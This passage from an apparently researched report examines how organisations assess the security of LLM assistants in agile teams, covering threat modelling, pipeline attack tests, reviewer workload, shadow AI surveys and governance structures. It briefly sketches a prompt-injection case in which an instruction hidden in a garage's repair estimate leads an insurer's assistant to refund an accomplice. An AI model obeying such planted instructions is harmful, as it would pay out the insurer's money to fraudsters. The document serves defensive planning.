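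The bucket tasks rotate, and each team decides the order. A team on two-week sprints has 13 sprints in six months, so it can complete a bucket of up to 13 tasks in that time by doing one per sprint. However, a weakness that only one task would reveal could stay in the product for 13 releases. Microsoft accepts this and describes temporarily skipping some requirements as necessary for teams with short release cycles.

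Threat modelling is a task for every sprint, but it covers only the features and changes in that sprint. According to Microsoft's *Applying SDL Tasks to Sprints*, once a team has a first model, updates to it should usually be small. In the first sprint of Microsoft's *SDL-Agile Example*, the team adds its security tasks as high-priority items alongside the features.

At the end of every sprint, a security adviser confirms that the team has done the every-sprint tasks and one task from each bucket, missed no deadlines, and left no serious security bugs open. A team must request an exception to skip a requirement, and the exception lasts at most six months. Longer exceptions can need more senior approval. For a moderately important requirement, the team's own security champion (a developer who takes a particular interest in security) might approve a two-week exception, while a six-month one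 might go to senior management.

Microsoft's *Appendix T*, a list of frequently asked questions, explains that the company chose not to require occasional sprints devoted entirely to security, because they would delay features. This is a compromise between security and speed. Microsoft's 50% figure doesn't show how well the compromise worked, because it describes the original SDL.

### What happened when agile teams tried threat modelling

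Agile teams found it hard to start threat modelling and had no plans to keep it up, according to *Challenges and Experiences with Applying Microsoft Threat Modeling in Agile Development Projects* (Cruzes, Jaatun and colleagues, 2018). The researchers worked with five product teams at a company that made systems for managing vehicle fleets, public transport information and ticketing, and had fewer than 100 employees in Norway, Poland and Finland. They observed eight threat modelling sessions, typically one to two hours long, and identified 21 challenges.

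Some teams spent more than ten hours on their data flow diagram and felt that it took time away from development. The sessions covered less of the diagrams than the researchers had expected, and ended after two or three per team. Most teams didn't prioritise writing up the threats. Team members were also unsure when they would find time to address threats to parts of the product they considered finished.

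None of the teams had a plan for updating its diagram. They mainly expected to do the work once, and then again in perhaps a year. A team on two-week sprints would complete 26 sprints in that time. The researchers admit that they struggled to say how often teams should repeat the work.

These teams were modelling threats for the first time, so they had to do all the work of creating the first diagram. Microsoft's approach relies on later updates taking little effort, but teams that never update the diagram do the initial work without that benefit. The study covered one company, and a researcher with security expertise ran the sessions, so teams working alone might have struggled more. Three of the four researchers returned to the subject in a journal article, *Adopting threat modelling in agile software development projects* (Bernsmed, Cruzes and colleagues, 2021).

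Tøndel, Jaatun and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative Security Risk Estimation in Agile Software Development*, observe that agile teams in general do not keep assessing security risks as they work. Cruzes and colleagues also recall that in their group's earlier trials of threat modelling games with university students, customers told some of the student teams to drop security in favour of features.

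One remedy is to narrow the scope of each session. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers*, published on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, advises teams to start with only the part of the system they are working on. It describes teams that tried to analyse everything and ran out of time and patience before identifying any real threats.

Teams can also fit security assessment into sprints by having an LLM do some of the writing. Asad (2026) argues in *Designing a Security-First Scrum Framework with AI Enhancements* that teams postpone security tasks because customers see no immediate benefit from them. Asad built a prototype in which an LLM reads each backlog item and adds likely misuses and security conditions that the team must meet before the item counts as finished. Only four people evaluated the prototype, so the favourable results are preliminary.

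### Changes that never appear as code

Microsoft's rule that a team should model only what it changes in a sprint depends on the team knowing what has changed. This is a reasonable assumption for ordinary software, where developers submit most changes as code, a colleague reviews them, and a build pipeline (the automated steps that turn code into a release) tests the result.

People can change a generative AI system's behaviour by editing a prompt, adding documents to the collection it searches, granting it a tool or switching to another model. A product owner may be able to edit the prompt on a settings page, and staff in another department may add documents to a shared folder without knowing that the assistant reads them. The supplier can also change the system's behaviour by updating the model, without anyone in the organisation doing anything.

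The team can track many of these changes by storing prompts, tool permissions, document sources and the model's version number alongside the code. An edit to a prompt then goes through the same review and tests as an edit to the program. This would not reveal what a new document contains, or whether staff have stopped checking the assistant's replies.

Teams therefore need a list of events that trigger a reassessment. *Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025) suggests updating a threat model when the team plans a new feature or a change to the architecture, after a security incident, and when attackers use a new tactic against someone else's product. It also recommends periodic reviews, for example every year, because threats can change slowly without any single event drawing attention to them.

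Security assessments are better updated in response to specific events than on a schedule alone. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop about models of AI risk, relying only on a schedule leads to too few updates when things change fast and wasted work when they don't. The paper suggests triggers such as a significantly more capable model, a new kind of attack, new test results and the failure of a core assumption.

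The workshop paper also proposes recording the assumptions behind each estimate, with the evidence for them. If the insurer's risk register had listed "staff read every reply before it goes out" as an assumption, the lead engineer's decision to let the email assistant send routine replies would have clearly called for a reassessment, even though the data flow diagram had not changed.

### One sprint with four changes

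Suppose the insurer's team makes four changes to the assistant in one two-week sprint.

| Change | Where somebody makes it | What an attacker gains | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product owner rewrites the prompt to make replies friendlier | A settings page | The model may be more willing to do what a stranger asks | Automated test |
| The claims department adds garages' repair estimates to the documents the assistant searches | A shared folder | Garages can now get text to the model | Short check |
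| The lead engineer adds a tool for refunding premiums | The code and the assistant's permissions | A successful attack can now take money | Full reassessment |
| The head of IT platforms switches to the supplier's new model | A configuration file | Attacks that used to fail may now work | Longer automated test, then a short check of the results |

An automated test is enough for the prompt edit if ordinary code limits what the assistant can do. But if the old prompt contained the only rule against discussing other people's policies, the edit might have removed a safeguard. In that case, a person should check the edit, and the team should move the rule into code.

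For the repair estimates, a security specialist might spend half an hour finding out who can add files to the folder and whether the assistant could quote one customer's estimate to another. If the claims department had instead added the insurer's own brochures, which outsiders can't edit, the automated test would have been enough.

The refund tool needs a full reassessment because it changes the worst case from a leaked record to a stolen payment. The team has to update the diagram, work through the threats again, and choose safeguards such as a cap on each refund. It also has to ask the risk owner to accept the remaining risk, because the earlier sign-off covered an assistant that could not make payments.

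The new model doesn't change what the assistant is allowed to do, so the team can keep its diagram, but it needs to repeat its attack tests with more attempts than usual. Somebody should read the results before the switch. The team would need to do a full reassessment if the new model performed much worse or added an ability, such as reading images, that gave attackers another way in.

The team could make a serious mistake by assessing each change separately on the day it arrives. Once the assistant can both read garages' estimates and pay refunds, a dishonest garage could hide an instruction in an estimate telling the assistant to refund an accomplice's premium. Neither change makes this possible alone. The team should assess the refund tool as part of the system as it will be at the end of the sprint.

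### Attack tests in the build pipeline

A pipeline can run two types of attack test on an LLM application. One is a permission test, which leaves out the model and checks that the code refuses forbidden requests, so a single failure should stop the release.

A behaviour test sends attacks to the whole assistant, including the model. The test program might send 500 emails containing hidden instructions to a copy of the insurer's assistant that has fake customers and tools. One fake customer could have a distinctive policy number, and if that number appears in a reply to somebody else, the attack has worked. The program counts the successful attacks and compares the total with a threshold.

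The threshold can't sensibly be zero unless the model is extremely resistant. Suppose the assistant obeys 1% of the attacks, and the risk owner has accepted this because the permissions limit the damage. With 500 independent attempts, the chance that none succeeds is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A threshold of zero would therefore block more than 99% of releases even if the assistant had become no less secure, and the team would soon switch the test off.

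If the pipeline instead stops a release after more than ten successes, it gives few false alarms but can miss moderate deterioration.

| Attack success rate after the change | Expected successes in 500 attempts | Chance that the pipeline stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 5 | About 1% |
| 2% | 10 | About 42% |
| 3% | 15 | Almost 90% |
| 4% | 20 | About 99% |
| 8% | 40 | Almost 100% |

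The test would catch a model update that raised the success rate to 8%, but would usually miss one that doubled it to 2%. With 2,000 attempts and a threshold of 30, it would catch the doubling about 94% of the time, with the same false alarm rate as before. These figures assume independent attempts. Real attempts are less independent, so they should vary in wording, technique and task.

If each attempt costs two cents and takes ten seconds, a test of 500 attempts costs $10 and takes about four minutes when the program runs 20 at a time. A test of 2,000 attempts costs $40 and takes about 17 minutes. A team that tests 30 changes in a sprint would pay $300 for the shorter test or $1,200 for the longer one. It could run the shorter test on every change and the longer one only for new models and major releases.

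Automated tests also take staff time, because somebody has to investigate each failure and decide whether to change the assistant. Studies of scanners that attack running websites suggest that this work can determine whether a team accepts automated tests. *Bridging Security and Agility* (Thool, 2026) describes such scanners as often slow, easily broken when teams add them to a pipeline, and prone to producing long reports that developers struggle to use. In a case study of one agile team, complicated reports and interruptions to work were obstacles, while more automation and dedicated engineering support helped.

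*Integrating DAST in Kanban and CI/CD* (2025) covers a similar integration. It relies on interviews with ten people from one team who responded to an open invitation, and members who disliked the scanner may have been less likely to volunteer. Both works concern ordinary web weaknesses, which a scanner can usually reproduce. With generative AI, a test may fail because an attack succeeded 12 times instead of 10, and developers may find that harder to act on.

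Microsoft has had some success with automation on a larger scale. In 2024, it announced a move to a "continuous SDL" (Security Development Lifecycle) because its teams now released services daily or several times a day. In pilots of CodeQL, a tool that searches code for security flaws, teams resolved 92% of the resulting tasks on time. The company cautions that some of its security controls may never be fully automated.

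Automated tests that use a fixed set of attacks are also a poor guide to how well an assistant would withstand an attacker who adapts, as Nasr and colleagues showed. Developers may adjust the prompt until the known attacks fail, which improves the score without necessarily making the assistant safer. The security team can reduce this problem by keeping some attacks secret and replacing them regularly.

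A pipeline normally runs when somebody changes the code, so a supplier's update or a new document won't trigger it. Running the tests every night would catch the update within a day, but might still miss a malicious document, because the test attacks don't include the document's text. No test in the pipeline would detect that staff had stopped reading the assistant's replies.

### One specialist and 20 teams

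Even a small amount of human review per team quickly fills a specialist's time. Suppose one security specialist serves 20 teams and works 80 hours in each two-week sprint. Two hours of review per team takes 40 hours, leaving 40 for incidents, testing, training and other work. At four hours per team, review takes all 80 hours.

Two hours is only enough for about one threat modelling session. The sessions that Cruzes and colleagues observed typically took one to two hours, excluding preparation and follow-up. If every team needed a full eight-hour reassessment each sprint, the work would take 160 hours and occupy two specialists full-time.

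Triggers make the specialist's workload manageable. If five teams need a full reassessment in a given sprint and the other 15 need a one-hour check, the specialist spends 5 × 8 + 15 × 1 = 55 hours. This relies on teams reporting their changes honestly, since a one-hour check leaves little time to look for unreported ones. It also leaves little spare time for sprints in which more teams need full reassessments. Nine would bring the total to 83 hours.

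AI coding tools could increase the load by helping teams make changes faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

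The company met its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of developers also rose, so total pull requests grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much work.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
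| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, so about nine times as many received no human review. By the same calculation, the number with a written human comment appears to have risen by about two-thirds, which was far too slow to keep up with the total.

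He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are reassuring about obvious faults but are weak evidence about security. Developers usually reverse a change because something has visibly stopped working, but a product with a security weakness can work normally until someone attacks it. The researchers acknowledge that their measures do not cover defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain.

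The company was also unusually well placed to gain from AI. It put no limit on spending on coding tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. Other companies may see smaller increases. The study measured code reviews, so it is only indirectly relevant to security assessment, and only some code changes need a specialist. But if the number of changes needing a specialist also doubled, the two hours per team in the staffing example would become four, and the specialist's 40 spare hours would disappear.

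### How many organisations assess more than once?

Many organisations now assess the security of their AI tools, but fewer do so repeatedly. In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all those surveyed, 40% carried out periodic reviews, 24% assessed a tool only once, and roughly a third had no process.

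The World Economic Forum calls the 40% a clear sign of progress towards continuous assurance. The increase from 37% to 64% is large enough that some of the improvement is probably real, although the respondents may have differed between the two years. However, "periodic" is a weak standard, because an organisation that reviewed its tools once a year would count even if its teams changed them every fortnight.

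The question also referred to reviews before deployment, so it is unclear how many respondents look at a tool again once people are using it. "AI tools" could cover both an assistant bought from a supplier and one the organisation built. An assessment of a purchased tool might consist of reading the supplier's security certificate, from which the buyer would learn little about prompt injection.

Self-reported survey answers don't show how well anyone carried out the assessments, or whether an assessment ever led to a safeguard or stopped a release. A respondent can truthfully report a process that consists of a two-page form. Respondents also cannot report on systems they don't know about. A security executive might answer "yes" while another department connects an AI assistant to customer records without telling anyone.

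A more informative survey would ask what happened after the last change to a prompt, tool or model. It could also ask how many days passed before somebody repeated the attack tests, and whether the organisation postponed or cancelled a release because of the results.

### When to keep a hard gate

The organisation should keep a hard gate for a small group of high-risk systems, so that no change goes live until an authorised person has approved it. A system belongs in this group if an attacker who controlled the model could take money, expose sensitive records or do something else that staff could not undo. Monitoring is a poor substitute for these systems because it detects harm only after it has begun.

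Security gates can work with short sprints. Microsoft's agile security development lifecycle had a gate at the end of every sprint, and a team could not release if it had skipped a security task required every sprint without being granted an exception. Schwaber and Sutherland object to using Scrum's sprint review as a gate, but a team can hold back one risky feature at any point in the sprint and release everything else.

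The company that He and colleagues studied had no firm rule on which changes needed human review, and it sent more of them through automated review and approval as the volume of work grew. He and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and to monitor which code people no longer look at. Deciding in advance is particularly valuable for security, because a team with a deadline has a reason to decide that its own change is harmless.

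An approval gate delays useful features, and teams may look for ways around it if approval takes too long. Approval can also give false confidence, because it covers only the version of the system that the reviewer saw.

These drawbacks are much smaller if approval is required only for a short list of changes instead of every release. For a high-risk system, the list might include a new tool, wider access to data, a new source of outside text, a new model and the removal of a human check. Friendlier wording in a prompt would only need to pass the automated tests. The approver should also have a deadline, and approval should expire after a fixed period, as Microsoft's exceptions did.

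The specialist in the staffing example would have time for such a gate if few of the 20 teams ran high-risk systems. If two teams did, and each needed eight hours per sprint while the other 18 needed two hours each, the work would take 52 of the 80 available hours. If ten teams did, it would take 100 hours. An organisation that labels half of its systems high-risk will therefore have to hire more specialists or accept a queue.

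At the insurer, the refund tool would not pass the gate until the permission tests showed that the code rejected any refund above the cap or without a matching payment, and the head of customer service had accepted the remaining risk in writing. The team could still release part of the feature that sprint, with the assistant preparing refunds for an employee to check and pay.

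## What do teams do when approval is slow or restrictive?

Some teams that face slow or restrictive approval use unapproved AI and keep quiet about it. This is one source of shadow AI, the use of AI tools or systems without an organisation's approval or knowledge. Interviews show how this happens in particular companies. Shadow AI is common according to surveys, but they don't measure how much of it results from approval rules.

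### Rules and workarounds at three companies

In *Between Policy and Practice*, Neumann, Bischof and colleagues (2026) studied how agile software teams at three German organisations had adopted generative AI. They interviewed 17 developers, product owners and coaches for 30 to 45 minutes each between March and May 2025, and read the organisations' internal guidelines. The names in the table are pseudonyms.

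| Organisation | People interviewed | Who decides which AI tools to allow | Licensed tools | What employees also used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinoco, a 450-person software site of a large carmaker | 4 | Compliance department and top management | GitHub Copilot, Microsoft Copilot | ChatGPT |
| GMT, a software company with about 150 employees | 6 | Management, with an internal expert group | GitHub Copilot, Microsoft Copilot | ChatGPT |
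| Insight Inc., a consultancy with eight employees | 7 | No formal process | ChatGPT | Private accounts |

GMT had the most detailed rules. Its guideline sorted tools into the risk levels of the EU AI Act and listed the approved ones. Employees managed their own accounts, so they had to check whether a model was on the list. If nobody had evaluated it, they had to request an assessment or find an approved alternative. Interviewees said this discouraged them from experimenting.

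The guideline also required two independent, authorised people to review anything the AI produced and approve it by email before employees could use it. Neumann and colleagues call this rule unworkable. They give no timings, but a rough calculation supports them. If five developers each use ten AI-written pieces of code a day, and each reviewer needs five minutes per piece, the reviews take 50 × 2 × 5 = 500 minutes a day. That is more than eight hours of colleagues' time, not counting the time developers spend waiting for replies.

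ChatGPT was the most frequently used tool at GMT even though the company had not approved it. Dinoco's employees used it too, under an informal agreement that they did so in their "private time", although several said they used it for work. The agreement let everyone avoid a confrontation with the compliance department, whose approval process was a bottleneck, but it also removed a safeguard. According to one developer, Dinoco's contract for Copilot prevented the provider from training models on the company's data, but did not cover private ChatGPT accounts.

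Some employees had another reason to avoid the official route, because they worried that using generative AI would lead to awkward questions from their supervisors, especially if they had no results to show. Unlike a private account, a formal request creates a record that a supervisor can ask about.

Neumann and colleagues conclude that banning a useful tool without offering a practical alternative leads people to use it informally. Their cases only partly support this. Dinoco and GMT did offer alternatives, although data protection rules limited what employees could enter into them. Insight Inc. had no approval process and paid for ChatGPT, yet its employees sometimes used private accounts for sensitive topics because they wanted to keep that data separate. Those accounts left the company with the least visibility into its most sensitive material, for reasons unrelated to slow approval.

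### Does this apply to teams that build AI products?

These teams used AI to write code, requirements and emails. They were not building products on a language model, so the findings apply only by analogy to teams that are.

Employees who want to use a chatbot and teams that want to launch a product have similar incentives to get around approval, because waiting holds up their work and somebody else decides how long they wait. An employee needs only a browser to get around a rule about chatbots, but a product team needs an account with a model supplier, access to company data and a way to release its work. An organisation that controls these can make it hard to launch an entire product in secret.

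Partial workarounds are easier. A team might build a prototype on an unapproved model and ask for approval only once customers depend on it. At the insurer, instead of waiting six weeks for approval of the refund tool, a lead engineer could let the email assistant use an existing function for crediting customers' accounts and describe this as a minor change. The security team would know that the assistant existed but would misjudge what an attacker could do with it.

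### IBM's figures on breached organisations

The most widely quoted figures on shadow AI come from an annual study of data breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts it, and IBM (2026) sponsors and analyses it. The latest edition covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. The table compares it with IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), taking the 2026 figures from ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026).

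| Finding | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Had a security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Had strict approval processes for AI deployments | 45% | 38% |
| Had no finished AI governance policy | 63% | 68% |
| Had an incident involving their own AI models or applications | 13% | 21% |
| Lacked proper AI access controls, among those with such an incident | 97% | 92% |
| Coordinated governance and security teams | Not asked | 19% |

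The 68% without a finished policy consists of 35% with no policy, down from 41%, and 33% who were still writing one, up from 22%. Organisations could select several practices in the question about coordination, so the 19% does not mean that the other 81% deliberately kept the two teams apart.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) confirms the 92% figure, but it applies only to the roughly one in five organisations (about 126 of 602) that reported an attack on their AI models or applications. IBM asked about shadow AI incidents in a separate question. Hindsight may also have inflated the figure, since people whose AI system has just been breached are likely to judge its access controls inadequate. But only 40% of the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data, so the weakness was widespread.

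The fall in strict approval from 45% to 38% is harder to interpret because the two figures may be shares of different groups. The 2025 figure covered only the 37% of organisations that had an AI governance policy, so it equals about 17% of the whole sample. If IBM calculated the 2026 figure in the same way, it equals about 12%. But Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) presents the 38% as a share of organisations in general. If that is right, strict approval may have become more common.

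The rise in shadow AI incidents is large enough that some of it is probably real. In the 2025 report, another 11% of organisations were unsure whether they had experienced such an incident. Even if all of them had, the total would have been 31%, well below 43%. However, organisations can report only the incidents they detect. In a survey of 1,200 security professionals by the security vendor Bitdefender, 47% said they lacked full visibility of the AI tools employees used, according to TechTarget's *Employees' shadow AI use is poorly monitored, survey finds*. An organisation that started looking for shadow AI during the year would have found more incidents even if its employees had behaved the same.

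### Why the figures do not show that strict approval causes shadow AI

IBM's figures cannot establish whether strict approval makes shadow AI more or less likely. Strict approval apparently became less common while shadow AI incidents became more common, but the two figures are separate totals, so they do not show whether the organisations with strict approval were the ones with shadow AI incidents. Ponemon also draws a new sample each year, so no individual company necessarily relaxed its rules.

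Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, which can create a misleading pattern. Suppose 1,000 organisations have strict approval and 1,000 have loose approval, and 100 in each group suffer a breach through shadow AI, so strict approval makes no difference to shadow AI breaches. Suppose also that the strict organisations are more careful in general, so only 100 of them suffer other kinds of breach, compared with 300 of the loose ones. In a study of breached organisations, shadow AI would account for 100 of the 200 breaches in the strict group (50%) and 100 of the 400 in the loose group (25%). Strict approval would look harmful only because the study left out the organisations that had avoided a breach.

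Unapproved use of AI can also lead to strict rules. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts how Samsung banned generative AI tools after discovering in 2023 that some staff had put confidential source code into a public chatbot. A survey taken afterwards would have found both a strict rule and a shadow AI incident at the company, although the incident led to the rule.

Many of the employees involved may have had no approval rule to avoid, since about two-thirds of IBM's sample had no finished AI policy. Some people also don't know their employer's rules. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (2026) reports that about 14% of employees surveyed by TrustedTech, a technology company, used AI tools at work without knowing whether their employer approved of the tools.

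IBM also sells identity, encryption and security automation products, which its findings support buying. This gives the company a reason to emphasise rising incidents and missing controls, but it does not make the numbers wrong, and sales of these products do not depend on strict approval being to blame. The sample was not random, and the researchers consider it biased towards organisations with more mature security.

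### What would test the claim

A company could test whether slow approval causes shadow AI by shortening the wait in a randomly chosen half of its departments, while keeping the questions and the standard for approval the same. It would compare unapproved AI use in the two halves for several months before and after the change. AI use is growing nearly everywhere, so a company that changed every department at once could not separate the effect of faster approval from the general trend.

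The company would need the date of every request and decision, and the number of refusals. It should measure shadow AI from login and network records, because employees have reasons to hide it and incidents are too rare in one company to be a useful measure. A separate trial could relax the approval standard while keeping the wait the same, since a quick refusal may push people towards unapproved tools as much as a slow approval does.

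Vanta, which sells security compliance software, analysed records from more than 15,000 businesses. Its article *Workers are quietly using unapproved AI tools at work* (2026), published by KESQ, reports that 70% of the businesses had shadow AI. At the average customer, employees reinstalled revoked tools more than 100 times in 30 days.

Vanta argues that many employees skip approval when it is too slow, so fast review is itself a security measure. Its figures show that removing a tool often fails to stop its use, but they do not include approval times, so they cannot show that slow approval was the reason. Vanta also reports that only 2% of shadow IT suppliers ever go through a security review, but the figure is low partly because Vanta defines shadow IT as software that never got official approval.

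### Too slow or too easy?

People who want faster approval argue that a security team cannot protect a project it doesn't know about. Chase Cunningham, a security strategist who advises several vendors, told TechTarget that a blanket ban often pushes AI use "further underground". People who want stricter approval reply that an easy approval can be worse than none, because it signs off a system that nobody has examined. A security team using a ten-minute form about passwords and encryption would approve the insurer's assistant without asking whether it reads email from strangers.

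*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 32 senior people at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services, held between December 2025 and April 2026. Only one operator reported no shadow AI, and it credited early and comprehensive blocking of unapproved tools. This suggests that blocking can work, although an operator that blocks tools on its own network may not see what employees do on their phones.

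At the other operators, shadow AI appeared before the approved tools and continued after they arrived, so faster approval might reduce the problem without ending it. The interviewees described informal use of public chatbots. They did not mention agents or safety-critical uses, and they reported no major incidents.

Some people would ignore any approval process. In TrustedTech's survey, nearly a third of employees said they would keep using AI tools even if their employer banned the tools and might discipline them. Shadow AI was more common among decision-makers (65%) than among other employees (31%). Managers who bypass the rules themselves are poorly placed to enforce them, and they may not notice how long others wait for approval.

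The disagreement is about what share of projects come to review and what share of their weaknesses the review finds. Multiplying the two gives the share of all weaknesses that the organisation discovers. The invented numbers below show how either a slow review or an easy one can leave weaknesses undiscovered.

| Type of review | Projects that come to it | Weaknesses it finds in those projects | Share of all weaknesses found |
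|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, with a two-month wait | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Ten-minute form | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Half-day expert check within a week | 80% | 60% | 48% |

The half-day check does best here, but with different numbers the thorough review would do best. For example, if 60% of projects came to the thorough review, it would find 54% of the weaknesses. No study has measured both the share of projects that come to an approval process and the share of their weaknesses it finds. The number of specialists also limits how many expert checks an organisation can offer.

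The ten-minute form also lets the security team know that the project exists, a benefit the calculation leaves out. When attackers put a backdoor into LiteLLM in March 2026, a security team with a list of projects and their components could have contacted every team that used it. Even a form that finds almost no weaknesses is useful for this, provided nobody treats it as a security approval.

The calculation also assumes that the projects that skip review are no more dangerous than the rest, but teams that expect a refusal have the strongest reason to skip it. A thorough review with a long wait may therefore cover the safest 40% of projects, while an assistant that can read customer records and send email goes live unreviewed. Tiered review is meant to avoid this by reserving the long wait for high-risk projects, but it depends on teams describing their projects honestly.

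## Which organisational arrangements have been tried, and do they work?

Organisations have tried at least five arrangements for assessing the security risk of AI projects, but nobody appears to have published a study showing that any of them makes projects more secure. The evidence is mostly case studies, opinion surveys and companies' accounts of their own practice, which are more useful for learning how each arrangement operates and fails than for measuring how much it helps.

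Companies often find plans harder to carry out than to write. In a Sedgwick survey of 300 senior leaders at Fortune 500 companies, the biggest challenge was the rapid pace of change in AI, followed by difficulty in executing governance (Fortune, 2025).

Five of the six AI governance controls that IBM measured in both its 2025 and 2026 studies of breached organisations became less common, according to ComplexDiscovery. IBM draws a new sample each year. Regular audits for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%, for example, and staff training on AI risks fell from 36% to 30%. Only adversarial testing rose, from 22% to 25%.

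### A named owner and a responsibility matrix

A responsibility matrix is a table with tasks down one side and people across the top. The usual version, RACI, marks who is responsible for doing each task, who is accountable for the result, whom to consult and whom to inform. It addresses unclaimed risk because a row with nobody marked accountable is easy to spot. A matrix for the insurer's email assistant might look like this.

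| Task | Head of customer service | Lead engineer | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the assistant a new tool | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted |
| Let replies go out unread | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted |
| Repeat the attack tests after a model update | Accountable | Consulted | Responsible |
| Suspend the assistant during an attack | Informed | Consulted | Accountable and responsible |

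A matrix covers only the tasks that somebody thought to list. Without the second row, the lead engineer could still have let the assistant send unread replies without asking anyone. The matrix also gives nobody any power, so the person marked accountable may still be unable to stop a release.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried a matrix on two real projects as part of a method for outside assessors. The matrix had six groups of people, from leaders to affected communities, and covered every stage from choosing the system's purpose to monitoring it. One project was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, and the other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance.

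Real teams did not divide roles as neatly as the matrix does. Four of the 11 people interviewed held more than one role, and three people on the housing project were each a designer, developer and deployer. When the same person builds a system and checks that it is ready, the matrix can look complete even though nobody independent has reviewed the work. Staff turnover also caused problems, as three successive teams had worked on the housing system. Experts who reviewed the method suggested adding a role for "integrators" at companies that build on a supplier's model.

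The trial did not test whether the matrix improved anything, and neither project was about security. But the trial suggests that a matrix should name a current person for each task, and that somebody should check it whenever people leave. Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report recommends something similar for agents, with a named human sponsor for each one and its own identity rather than an employee's.

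### Cross-functional committees

A committee of people from security, legal, IT and the business addresses the problems of split responsibility and missing knowledge. Its members review proposals, set conditions and either make the decision or advise the person who does.

*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review by Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), found 19 frameworks for governing AI in healthcare. All gave multidisciplinary bodies a crucial role. However, 17 scored 3 or less out of 7 on implementability, which covers matters such as feasibility, resources and likely barriers. Only six of the 19 came from primary studies. The agreement therefore shows that framework designers favour multidisciplinary bodies, but it is not evidence that these bodies work.

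*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital where medical leadership, lawyers, cybersecurity staff and clinicians together developed the rules for a generative AI tool. The medical leadership decided collectively to put the tool into use. Doctors from several specialties helped to define its uses and test its interface. Before launch, they attended a one-hour demonstration session meant to reveal its limitations.

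That hospital avoided a common weakness of committees by including people with the authority to approve the tool. An hour's demonstration is good for finding confusing screens and unrealistic assumptions about clinical work, but is unlikely to reveal an attack that succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The paper does not compare the hospital with one that had no such process.

Committees also meet too rarely to follow a product that changes every two weeks. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a protocol for AI-enabled psychotherapy in virtual reality, proposes a formal review every six months, or once every 13 two-week sprints. It reduces the problem by adding checks before major updates and a short checklist, which covers whether the data the system collects has changed and whether its emergency stop rules are intact. It also makes the committee's chair accountable, so the group cannot share the blame for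 a bad decision.

### Security staff in product teams, or in the centre

Some organisations put a security specialist inside a product team. The specialist attends planning meetings, hears about a new tool before anyone builds it, and can suggest a safer design while the design is still easy to change. This addresses late reviews and the developers' lack of security knowledge.

A specialist embedded in a team may gradually adopt the team's priorities, especially if the product manager writes their performance review. Ren and colleagues' interviewees described a similar effect among testers who worked closely with developers. Embedding is also expensive, because placing one specialist in each of 20 teams requires 20 people with rare skills, and many companies cannot fill the posts they have. Lagonsin reports that in the IANS survey of 113 CISOs, only 41% of those optimistic about managing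 AI risk had a fully staffed security team, compared with 9% of the pessimists.

The closest thing to outcome evidence is IBM's 2026 breach study. It associated DevSecOps, which builds security into the everyday work of developing and running software, with breaches that cost $253,805 less than average. That was the largest saving among the 30 factors IBM examined, and about 5% of the average cost of $4.99 million. But DevSecOps includes automated tools as well as people, and companies that adopt it may be better run in other ways. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the figure also cannot show whether DevSecOps prevents breaches.

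A central AI security team writes common standards for the whole organisation, tests systems for many teams and notices when several departments make the same mistake. Without one, standards can vary from project to project. At the company with the document-tagging tool, one leader told Kim and colleagues that no central team dictated documentation standards.

The greatest advantage of a central team may be that it can build a safeguard once for all the product teams. Suppose 20 teams each need three weeks to write code that checks a customer's identity before the model sees any records, for a total of 60 weeks. If the central team spends six weeks on a shared version and each product team needs one week to connect it, the total is 26 weeks. This reduces engineering effort, the obstacle that the IBM developers mentioned most often.

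Central teams can lose touch with the products they review, and a queue forms when every team needs them at once. Michael Isensee, a cybersecurity partner at KPMG, says that many companies still see the CISO as a "business blocker", and that projects then go ahead without the security team. KPMG advises companies on this problem, but his description fits the workarounds in the German interviews.

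For most organisations, a central team that builds shared safeguards and lends specialists to a few high-risk projects seems the best compromise. The specialists should still report to the head of security, so that a product manager cannot overrule their findings. This recommendation is based on reasoning about cost and incentives, because no study has compared the two arrangements with the same number of specialists.

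### Tiered review

Tiered review gives low-risk projects a quick check and reserves thorough review for dangerous ones. It addresses slow approval and the shortage of specialists. If 100 projects each need an eight-hour review, the work takes 800 hours. If only 20 need the full review and the other 80 need half an hour each, it takes 200 hours.

The saving depends on putting projects in the right tier. If five of the 20 dangerous projects end up in the quick lane, those five get half an hour of attention and an official approval.

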